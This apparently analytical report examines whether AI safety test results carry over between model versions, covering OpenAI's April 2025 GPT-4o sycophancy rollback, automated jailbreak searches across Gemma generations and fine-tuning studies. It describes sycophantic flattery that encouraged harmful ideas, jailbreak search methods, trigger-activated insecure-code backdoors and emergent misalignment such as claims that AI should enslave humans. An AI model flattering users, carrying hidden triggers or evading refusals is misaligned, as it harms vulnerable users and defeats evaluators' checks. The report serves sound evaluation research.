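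The 510(k) process lets a device cleared by comparison with an earlier one become the predicate (the device used for comparison) for a later one, which the EU Code, on its most likely reading, does not allow. Small differences can add up over a long chain of comparisons. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg's *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traces one artificial hip, the DePuy ASR XL, through more than five decades of earlier devices. No clinical trial had tested the implant before it went on sale. Its maker recalled it in 2010, after too many patients had needed a second operation.

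### What happened after recalls

A recalled device can still be a predicate. The law excludes devices that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded, but most recalls are voluntary actions by manufacturers. In some recalls, the manufacturer corrects the device or its instructions while hospitals keep using it. The FDA classifies the most serious recalls, those involving a reasonable chance of serious injury or death, as Class I.

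Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, in the medical journal *JAMA*. They identified all 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) process that had a Class I recall from 2017 to 2021. They then traced each device's predicates and the later devices that had used it as a predicate.

Of the 156 recalled devices, 127 had identifiable predicates, and 56 of these (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. 104 of the 156 had served as predicates for 265 later devices, and 50 of those 104 (48%) had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

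These percentages alone don't show that a recalled predicate makes a device riskier. Some kinds of device, such as ventilators and infusion pumps, may have many recalls because a fault in them can kill, and their predicates are usually devices of the same kind. So Kadakia and colleagues also compared devices cleared on recalled predicates with matched controls. The devices with recalled predicates had 6.4 times the controls' risk of a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

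The difference is large but relative. If 1% of the control devices were eventually recalled, a ratio of 6.4 would mean that about 6.4% of devices with recalled predicates were too. Matching also can't remove every difference between the groups. A new device may have inherited a design fault, or the same manufacturer may have had poor quality control throughout. Either way, reviewers could have used the predicate's recall as a warning.

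The study also didn't compare the 510(k) process with full premarket approval, so we can't use it to estimate how many recalls a full review of every device would have prevented. Its evidence on the choice of predecessor supports the EU's requirement that a company have no grounds to believe the reference's risks are unacceptable, and suggests enforcing it strictly when the reference has had a serious incident. The EU's six-month rule goes further than US law, under which the recall of a predicate doesn't automatically reopen the clearance of devices that relied on it.

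The FDA moved in a similar direction in September 2023 with draft guidance on choosing predicates. It recommended avoiding devices with unresolved safety problems in their design or use, or with recalls related to their design. The guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, so the law on which devices can be predicates stayed the same.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

A device manufacturer normally needs a new clearance when it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to the intended use. This is awkward for makers of AI devices, who may want to retrain them every few months. In 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let the FDA review certain updates before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled device software in December 2024.

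In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out a protocol for making them, and assesses their benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission as long as it follows the protocol.

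For example, software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might be cleared for scanners from two companies, with a plan that allows retraining on images from a third. The protocol could require testing on 1,000 new images not used in training, and set minimum rates for detecting strokes and for correctly ruling them out, both overall and for each scanner. If the retrained software meets every minimum, its manufacturer may release it. If it misses too many strokes on one of the old scanners, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan, however well it does on the new one. An update that also looked for tumours would change the intended use and need a new submission.

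Such a plan reduces later reviews without assuming that the old test results still hold. The manufacturer tests every update against pass marks set before anyone knew the results or had a release date to meet. To guard against drift, any other manufacturer that later uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one changed under the plan.

The study by Kadakia and colleagues can't be used to judge how well these plans work, because the recalls it started from ended in 2021, before Congress authorised the plans. The argument for the plans is good when a device has one narrow task and its errors are easy to count. But a general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, and some of the most worrying changes in its behaviour are ones nobody thought to include in a protocol.

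Still, a developer could use such a plan for limited changes, such as a filter update that doesn't change the model's weights. The EU Code already requires some of the same planning. In its report on a model, a developer must describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. If it makes a deliberate change that materially undermines that case, it must update the report and complete a full assessment before releasing the change. It may reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Developers could make these conditions more useful by stating them as measurements. For example, a report could say that its conclusion about cyberattacks no longer holds if a new version completes more than one in twenty of the practice break-ins.

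## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a routine update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and encourage some of their harmful ideas. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release tests measured it, and the company withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI had plenty of prior evidence about GPT-4o. The model had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI had released several major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness.

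OpenAI explained the failure twice, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The software developer Willison (2025) found the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

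### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem without retraining the model. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 29 April that free users had the earlier version back and paying users would get it later that day.

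Some of the flattery was silly. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other answers were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

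### How several improvements made a worse model

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI starts from a base model, trains it on examples of good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

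OpenAI's engineers usually test many small changes separately and then combine them. The April update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment, and neither of its accounts gives the weights of the reward signals or reports an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

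An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan, and the reward for a candid answer is 0.30 higher than for a flattering one. Adding user ratings narrows this gap by 0.20, and a second change to the rewards narrows it by 0.15. With either change alone, the candid answer still earns a higher reward, by 0.10 or 0.15, so training continues to encourage candour and tests of the model may find little wrong. With both changes, the flattering answer earns 0.05 more, and training encourages flattery. A developer could notice the danger earlier by recording how much each change narrows the gap, as well as whether the model's answers get worse.

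A developer needs to test only the combination of changes it plans to release. Testing every possible combination is rarely practical, because ten changes can be combined in 1,013 ways. OpenAI tested the combined model, but the tests missed the problem because none measured sycophancy.

User ratings may not be the original source of the flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. After training on example answers alone, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models learned from fixed pairs of better and worse answers rather than ChatGPT ratings, so the study can't rule out OpenAI's explanation. Its results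 are also compatible with that explanation. If a model has already learned to flatter people before reinforcement learning begins, weakening whatever holds the flattery back may be enough to bring it out.

### What each check found

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. They covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI later said these tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

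OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a release, mostly for harm by malicious users, and tested the model's answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to decide whether to stop a launch. All of these tests could miss a model that praises a bad idea, because the user who proposes it has no malicious purpose and asks for nothing forbidden. OpenAI does red teaming and tests for the most severe risks mainly on frontier models and risky new products, and it doesn't say whether it did either for this update.

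OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, which the A/B test also counted, so the model could be expected to do well whether its answers had become more useful or only more pleasing.

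Averages from such a trial are also a poor measure of harm to the people most at risk. After releasing GPT-5 later that year, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. Even if the new version harmed all seven, the average results would barely change.

Finally, experienced staff spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and that, according to three employees, the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss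 sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal objection.

Tone and sycophancy may also be hard to separate. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher. According to the *Nature* paper's title, training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

### Why OpenAI overruled the testers

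The update had good test results, but a few experts had a bad feeling about it, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. OpenAI released it, citing positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The decision to release the update was less careless than it looks now. A tester's impression is hard to check, and experts may dislike a new style that most users would welcome. If any unease could stop a release, OpenAI might never improve the model's personality.

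However, the good A/B results were not evidence against what the testers had noticed. People would probably like a mildly sycophantic model and return to it often, so the trial would look good whether or not the testers were right. OpenAI could also have delayed the update long enough to write a short test of sycophancy, which would have measured what was then only a vague concern. This was quite feasible, since Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

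OpenAI knew about the hazard before the update. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, OpenAI's own guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made any of that research part of the release process. OpenAI also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. The earlier testing covered only some of the hazards OpenAI knew about, because the company had built release tests only for those.

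### What monitoring caught and what it missed

Within three days of release, monitoring revealed a problem that the earlier checks had missed. The problem was easier to catch and reverse because the change was sudden and obvious, users complained loudly, and OpenAI could still restore an earlier version.

This episode is good evidence for monitoring models after release and keeping a way to reverse updates. It is weaker evidence for letting monitoring replace tests before release, because the users were the test subjects. That may be tolerable when the problem is an annoying personality, but withdrawing a model does not remove weapon instructions that somebody has already copied. OpenAI similarly says it tests extensively before launch for known severe risks, and relies more on real-world use to find subtle problems such as changes in tone.

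Monitoring also worked less well than the quick rollback suggests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, which dated from late March and was known internally as GG, was also sycophantic, though OpenAI described it as having "more balanced behavior". Altman had said publicly that the "last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

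Warnings about the model's behaviour had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters don't attribute these cases to the April update, which was in use for only a few days, and they describe harm that continued through the spring and summer.

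Users quickly noticed that HH was worse than GG, the previous version, but that comparison could not show whether GG was good enough. A developer that restores a previous version also restores its faults, and needs an independent standard to find them.

### Changes to the release process

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even on the basis of experts' impressions and even if the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some models early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle changes in future, along with their known limitations. It concluded there is "no such thing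 as a 'small' launch". A rule that requires new tests only when a model becomes more capable would not have helped here.

OpenAI has publicly kept at least some of these promises. It published sycophancy results for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update made that October with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI says the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default models in August 2026, it published a separate system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026).

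But the commercial pressure that favoured HH continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Flattery in newer models

For GPT-5, OpenAI made a measure of sycophancy part of the training reward. OpenAI reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paying users.

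This is a large improvement, but training a model against a measure of sycophancy may teach it to avoid only the sycophancy that the measure detects. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi accepts that less blatant flattery is better in the short term, but he worries that this kind of training will eventually produce flattery that people don't notice.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, reports results that make the worry more plausible. He gave 106 models twenty everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and varied how the user asked. Many newer models were less likely to agree with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with a neutral question, whereas older ones tended to agree more. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 percentage points on average. One version of GPT-5.6 agreed 28 points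 less often than usual with the first wording and 48 points more often with the second. Parikh can't tell what caused this resistance, but if developers had trained against questions ending in "right?", a test that used only those questions would make the problem look fixed. He suggests changing the test's wording for each release.

Progress between versions has also been uneven. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured sycophancy in three generations of Google's Gemini on a five-point scale. Without special instructions, average sycophancy rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5. The best generation 3.0 model did about as well as the best 2.0 model. The evidence is limited because a Gemini model did the scoring, and the five people who checked a sample were Keough and people close to him, including three family members.

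The result may also depend on how people access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to four models through their chat apps and their APIs, and found that social sycophancy differed between the two. An evaluator who tests only the API may therefore misjudge what ordinary users get.

Longer conversations remain a weakness. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user put pressure on eight recent models over five messages, in 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. These rates don't describe ordinary chats, because the researchers chose difficult scenarios. But 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, so a test with a single question and answer would have missed them.

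Pulipaka and colleagues also tried telling the models to put accuracy first. GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophantic failures fell to 3.1%, but in a separate set of 110 scenarios its rate of ignoring or misrepresenting users' feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A second prompt, for both accuracy and warmth, reduced sycophantic failures to 8.2% without making the model colder, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules. A developer that measured only sycophancy would choose the first prompt and miss that it made the model worse at responding to users' feelings.

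## Four generations of Gemma under the same attacks

OpenAI missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of its release tests measured it. Developers are usually better prepared for jailbreaks, since they can save the attacks that worked on one version and retry them on the next. In *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, Mitra (2026) tested how much a developer can learn from doing so, using four generations of Gemma, a family of Google language models whose weights anyone can download.

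Mitra revised the paper in November 2026 to correct how it counted successful attacks. The revised figures are much lower than the originals and are stronger evidence against relying on old attacks.

### How the search worked

Mitra started with 400 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse. They fall into seven categories of harm, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. A program reworded or disguised these requests and sent them to a Gemma model. A second, smaller language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, whether it was harmful and whether it was relevant.

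The program sorted its attacks into slots, one for each combination of harm category, type of approach and type of disguise, and kept the highest-scoring attack in each. It altered and combined these attacks to make new ones. Each run consisted of 200 rounds of 50 attacks. The slots make the program look for many kinds of weakness, whereas a simple search for the best attack might produce thousands of variations on one trick.

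Mitra ran this search three times on each generation, with different random starting points, and then replayed each final collection of attacks on the other three generations. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in a collection that drew a harmful answer. It is higher than the rate for the original requests because a program has already improved the attacks over many rounds.

| Generation | Parameters | Original requests | Attacks from a fresh search |
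|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 5.2% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 5.2% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 11.3% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 4.6% | 12.3% |

Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable of the four generations and Gemma 4 the least, so safety did not improve with every generation.

### What a replay would have missed

Attacks from one generation rarely worked on another. Replayed attacks succeeded 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, and the rate for old attacks on Gemma 3 was 4.5% to 6.7%.

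Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than Gemma 2 when each model faced a fresh search for attacks: 33.7% of the attacks worked on Gemma 3, compared with 19% on Gemma 2. A team that only replayed its Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 could easily have concluded that the new model was much harder to attack, because no more than 6.7% of them would have worked.

A real team would probably save only the attacks that had worked. Mitra's collections also contain failures, because each slot keeps its best attack even if that attack never succeeds, and this makes the replay rates look low. But even if every successful replay came from an attack that had worked before, at most about a third of the attacks that had worked would have worked again on Gemma 3, so the team would still have seen what looked like a large improvement.

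The replay is misleading because the program kept the attacks that did best against Gemma 2, and some of these probably exploited quirks of that model. Those attacks would do worse on almost any other model, even one that was no safer. Attacks developed against newer generations also mostly failed on older ones. Google can't have prepared Gemma 1 for attacks that Mitra's program developed against Gemma 4 two years later, so a low replay rate doesn't show that a developer has fixed anything.

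Replaying an old attack is a good way to check whether a known vulnerability remains. If the attack works, the developer has a specific problem to fix. If it fails, a slightly different attack may still work. *REPRO* (2026), a paper on automated red teaming, reports that attacks on older versions of the Grok model often worked on later ones with little adaptation, although the researchers didn't measure how often. A replay reveals even less about new vulnerabilities, because nobody selected the old attacks to find them.

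A simpler test, running the original 400 requests without any search, would have given the team a better warning. The requests' success rate rose from 5.2% on Gemma 2 to 11.3% on Gemma 3. If each request were an independent trial, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 comparisons. Running the fixed set on both versions was enough to detect the regression, although Mitra argues that fixed benchmarks provide only a snapshot. The fixed set understated the problem, since the fresh search succeeded three times as often.

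For models this small, the time a fresh search takes is a poor reason to skip it. Each search took about four hours, compared with about eight minutes for a replay. Searches on frontier models can cost much more, and their results are harder to compare between versions. As Bengio and colleagues point out, red teams can adapt their tests to a particular system, but the number of attack rounds and the tools available can change what they find. A developer could reasonably replay old attacks on every small update and use them as starting points for a new search before a major release.

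### Safer overall, but not against misinformation

The weaknesses also moved between categories of harm. The success rate for misinformation attacks rose from 16.7% on Gemma 2 to 79.6% on Gemma 3. If the seven categories counted about equally, misinformation alone would account for about 9 points of the 14.7-point rise in the overall rate.

Gemma 4 had the lowest overall attack success rate, and cybercrime attacks, which had been prominent in the first three generations, almost stopped working. But 52.8% of misinformation attacks succeeded, more than three times the rate on Gemma 2. A business that had managed without a misinformation filter on Gemma 2 could not safely assume it could do the same on Gemma 4.

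Google's own reports on these models are more uniformly positive. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a significantly lower rate of policy violations, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a low rate. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety. The Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports don't give violation rates, so readers can't compare the generations for themselves.

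Mitra's results may be compatible with Google's. The Gemma 4 report lists five kinds of content that Google's safety policies aim to prevent, and misinformation is not one of them. The list for Gemma 3 covers medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, but not misinformation in general. Google may therefore have improved the model in every category it measured while the model became easier to use for misinformation.

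Google did rely on tests of other models when it released Gemma 3. It ran a "streamlined" set of evaluations, reasoning that thoroughly testing a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. It reserved in-depth tests of dangerous capabilities for models that might pose a heightened risk. This reasoning is sensible for capabilities, as in the earlier example of a smaller sibling model under the EU Code. Google also tested Gemma 3's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards because the model had improved at science.

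The same reasoning would not work for refusals, because a less capable model may be more willing to answer. Google tested Gemma 3's refusals separately, with many adversarial requests and human raters. Mitra's findings mostly concern what the model was willing to answer, so they are not evidence that Google was wrong to shorten the capability tests.

### How far to trust the numbers

In the first version of the paper, Mitra counted an attack as successful whenever the model didn't refuse, even if it had misunderstood a disguised request and replied with harmless nonsense. In the revision, Mitra counts only answers that the judge classed as harmful.

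| Test | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh search on Gemma 3 | 68.7% | 33.7% |
| Replay on Gemma 3 | 44–46% | 4.5–6.7% |
| Fresh search on Gemma 4 | 33.9% | 12.3% |
| Replay on Gemma 4 | 14–18% | 1.4–2.8% |

According to Mitra, the old definition inflated the success rates of searches two- to threefold and those of replays six- to sixteenfold. Replay rates were probably inflated more because an attack designed for one model often draws a confused or bland answer from another, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Under the new definition, replayed attacks worked on Gemma 3 at most a fifth as often as fresh ones. Under the old definition, they appeared to work about two-thirds as often, which made a replay look like a tolerable substitute for a new search.

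Mitra also withdrew a claim that the difference between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 was statistically significant. Gemma 3 had the higher rate in all three runs, but this would happen one time in eight if the two models were equally vulnerable. Gemma 2's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. The comparison of the original requests gives some further support for a difference, but it used the same judge.

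That judge is a serious weakness. When Mitra had a larger model check a sample of its verdicts, it confirmed only 74% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.15. If a quarter of the successes were false in every generation, Gemma 3's rate would fall to about 25% and Gemma 2's to about 14%, so Gemma 3 would still be worse. But if the judge made more mistakes about misinformation than about other harms, the apparent shift towards misinformation could be overstated.

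The study also can't establish why Gemma 3 did worse. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests that the changes this required may have disrupted earlier safety training. Gemma 4 accepts images too, so any such damage was avoidable. Changes in the training data or methods could also be responsible. Gemma 3 may also have been better at understanding disguised requests, in which case the older models seemed safe partly because they failed to understand them. Gemma 4 is more than twice the size of Gemma 3, so it is hard to tell whether better safety training or greater size explains the recovery.

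### Evidence from other model families

Mitra studied only one family, but Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in three Anthropic models. For the two kinds of attack that Franco ran on all three, the success rate fell from 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Claude Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1. As in Mitra's study, the weaknesses also changed between models. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of adaptive attacks on child safety nearly halved, while the success rate of one-off persuasion attacks across all categories rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. Fable 5 was the most robust model overall but the weakest on misinformation.

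Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise. Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1, and an empty answer can't be harmful. Among attempts that drew an answer, adaptive search succeeded at similar rates against the three models, at 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%. The gap in persuasion remained, so Franco treats only that gap as a genuine regression in robustness.

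Fixed attack templates almost never worked on the two models Franco tried them on. They succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8, compared with 8.5% for adaptive search. A developer that tested only with old templates would have missed nearly all of this weakness, much like the team replaying attacks on Gemma 3. Fresh testing also has practical limits. Franco abandoned one set of adaptive attacks on Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

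In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) had already compared versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen and found that updates did not consistently make them more robust. One version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it but was the easiest of the three to mislead with altered questions or false answers.

Two recent studies reach opposite conclusions about whether newer GPT and Claude models are safer. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of four model families and had people rate the answers. The newer GPT and Claude models produced harmful answers more often than the older ones, partly because they refused less, while the researchers report slight improvements for Pixtral and Qwen. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant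 Control* (2026), which tested 72 models, found that GPT and Claude models became steadily safer with each release, while Gemini and Qwen improved less evenly. Both findings could be correct, because a model may get better at refusing dangerous instructions for a medical robot and worse at handling adversarial prompts with images.

Across all 72 models, the rank correlation between release date and the rate of safety violations was −0.61, where −1 would mean every newer model was safer than every older one. This is the best evidence here for expecting a new model to be safer. If the data are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of that size means the newer of two randomly chosen models is safer about 70% of the time.

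That 70% is better than the 56% from the earlier comparison of nine model families, but it still leaves a lot of doubt. By the ceiling calculation used for self-driving cars, a developer starting from 70% would need to be 83% confident that the new version would be safe enough even if it were worse than the old one. The 70% is also probably too high for consecutive versions, which are usually released closer together than two models picked at random.

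## Fine-tuning a model that has already been tested

Test results carried over badly between the four generations of Gemma, which is not very surprising because they were separate models. One might expect results to carry over better when a new version starts from already tested weights. Businesses often fine-tune a finished model on their own examples, such as customer-service conversations. If the original passed its safety tests, a business may assume that its own version would pass too.

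### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a model's earlier safety results may not hold after fine-tuning, even if the training data contain nothing harmful. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. On average, both models then gave more harmful answers than before. Other researchers later found a similar effect after training Llama on grade-school mathematics.

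A likely explanation is that refusal training comes late in a model's training and uses relatively little data. Further training changes the same weights without rewarding the model for refusing.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how reliably this loss can be measured. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from Alpaca and, separately, on the same number from Dolly. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance details such as the order of the examples. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave 440 unsafe requests to each of these 100 checkpoints, and to 50 more from a follow-up experiment, and used another model to judge whether the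 responses complied.

Every combination complied more often after fine-tuning, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through Dolly, two Llama models made the same way complied with 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests.

Some of this variation comes from how a model answers rather than how it was trained, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7, its score changed each time, and the scores of fine-tuned models varied more than those of the originals. Asked to insult Asian students, one Llama model scolded the user in one test and wrote racist abuse in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

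So a business that repeats its fine-tuning next month on the same data can't assume it will get the same score. If it set a limit of one percentage point on the acceptable increase in harmful answers, as in the earlier example of non-inferiority testing, it would need to test several fine-tuned versions several times each to check that limit reliably.

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the new data or the process of training caused the damage. When they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, the damage was much smaller. With the Dolly questions, the model became safer after the first pass, though it ended slightly less safe than the original. This suggests that the more the new examples differ from what the model would have written, the less an old test result should count.

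Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the names and links they give belong to versions that Meta and Mistral released without that training. If they used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and the results are better evidence of variation than of weakened refusals.

In their tests, however, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service, and the log recorded a safety evaluation. A company that controls the fine-tuning can apparently prevent much of the damage, at least when the data is harmless. But people who download a model's weights can train them without that check. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lermen and Rogers-Smith fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mixtral on harmful examples, and the share of unsafe requests the models refused fell from 100% to about 1%.

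### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. On eight questions they had selected about other subjects, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model claimed, for example, that AI should enslave humans, and it gave users malicious advice.

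The model trained on insecure code sometimes gave harmful advice in response to innocent questions, whereas a model that has stopped refusing is dangerous mainly when somebody asks it for something harmful. Betley and colleagues chose questions that tended to bring the behaviour out, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often it would occur in ordinary use. The effect was also weaker in most of the other models they tried.

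Training on secure code did not produce the effect. Nor did training on the same insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for a computer security class, so what matters seems to be the apparent intention behind the code as well as its flaws. (Inoculation prompting makes use of a similar idea.)

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. These models were misaligned when the trigger was present and seemed normal without it. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger would probably have missed the misalignment.

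A business that fine-tunes a model on code will naturally test the code the model writes. These experiments are a good reason to repeat the general behavioural tests too, even if the new data are narrow and the original model passed those tests easily. The experiments are weaker evidence about fine-tuning on carefully checked data, because producing the effect took thousands of bad examples.

### An audit of public fine-tunes

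Researchers choose the data in experiments like these. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) examined what happens in practice by testing models that other people had fine-tuned and shared on Hugging Face.

Their sample is small and far from random, so we can't use its averages to estimate how a typical public fine-tune behaves. They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four popular small models, cut the list to about 1,300 with a keyword filter, and had a language model score how well each one's creators had documented it. They then read the best-documented entries and picked a varied group by hand, including some that people had made unsafe on purpose. The final sample has eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B.

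On Han and Takahashi's 100-point scale, the eight Llama derivatives scored an average of 4.9 points lower than Meta's instruction-tuned version at resisting harmful requests. One of the eight is the raw model that Meta tuned to make that version, so it never had that version's safety training. It scored 17.5 points lower, and without it the average loss is 3.1 points. Another, Aegis-SFT-DPO, scored 14.2 points lower. Its results resemble the raw model's on all four of the audit's measures, so its creators may have started from the raw model too. The other six lost only about 1.3 points on average, ranging from 5.7 points lower to 6.2 points higher.

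The original model's score predicted the scores of those six models fairly well as a group, but poorly for any single model. The models' descriptions didn't help much either. For example, the model called Abliterated, a common label for models with their refusals removed, lost only 1.9 points. That may also mean that the benchmarks are not very good at detecting missing refusals.

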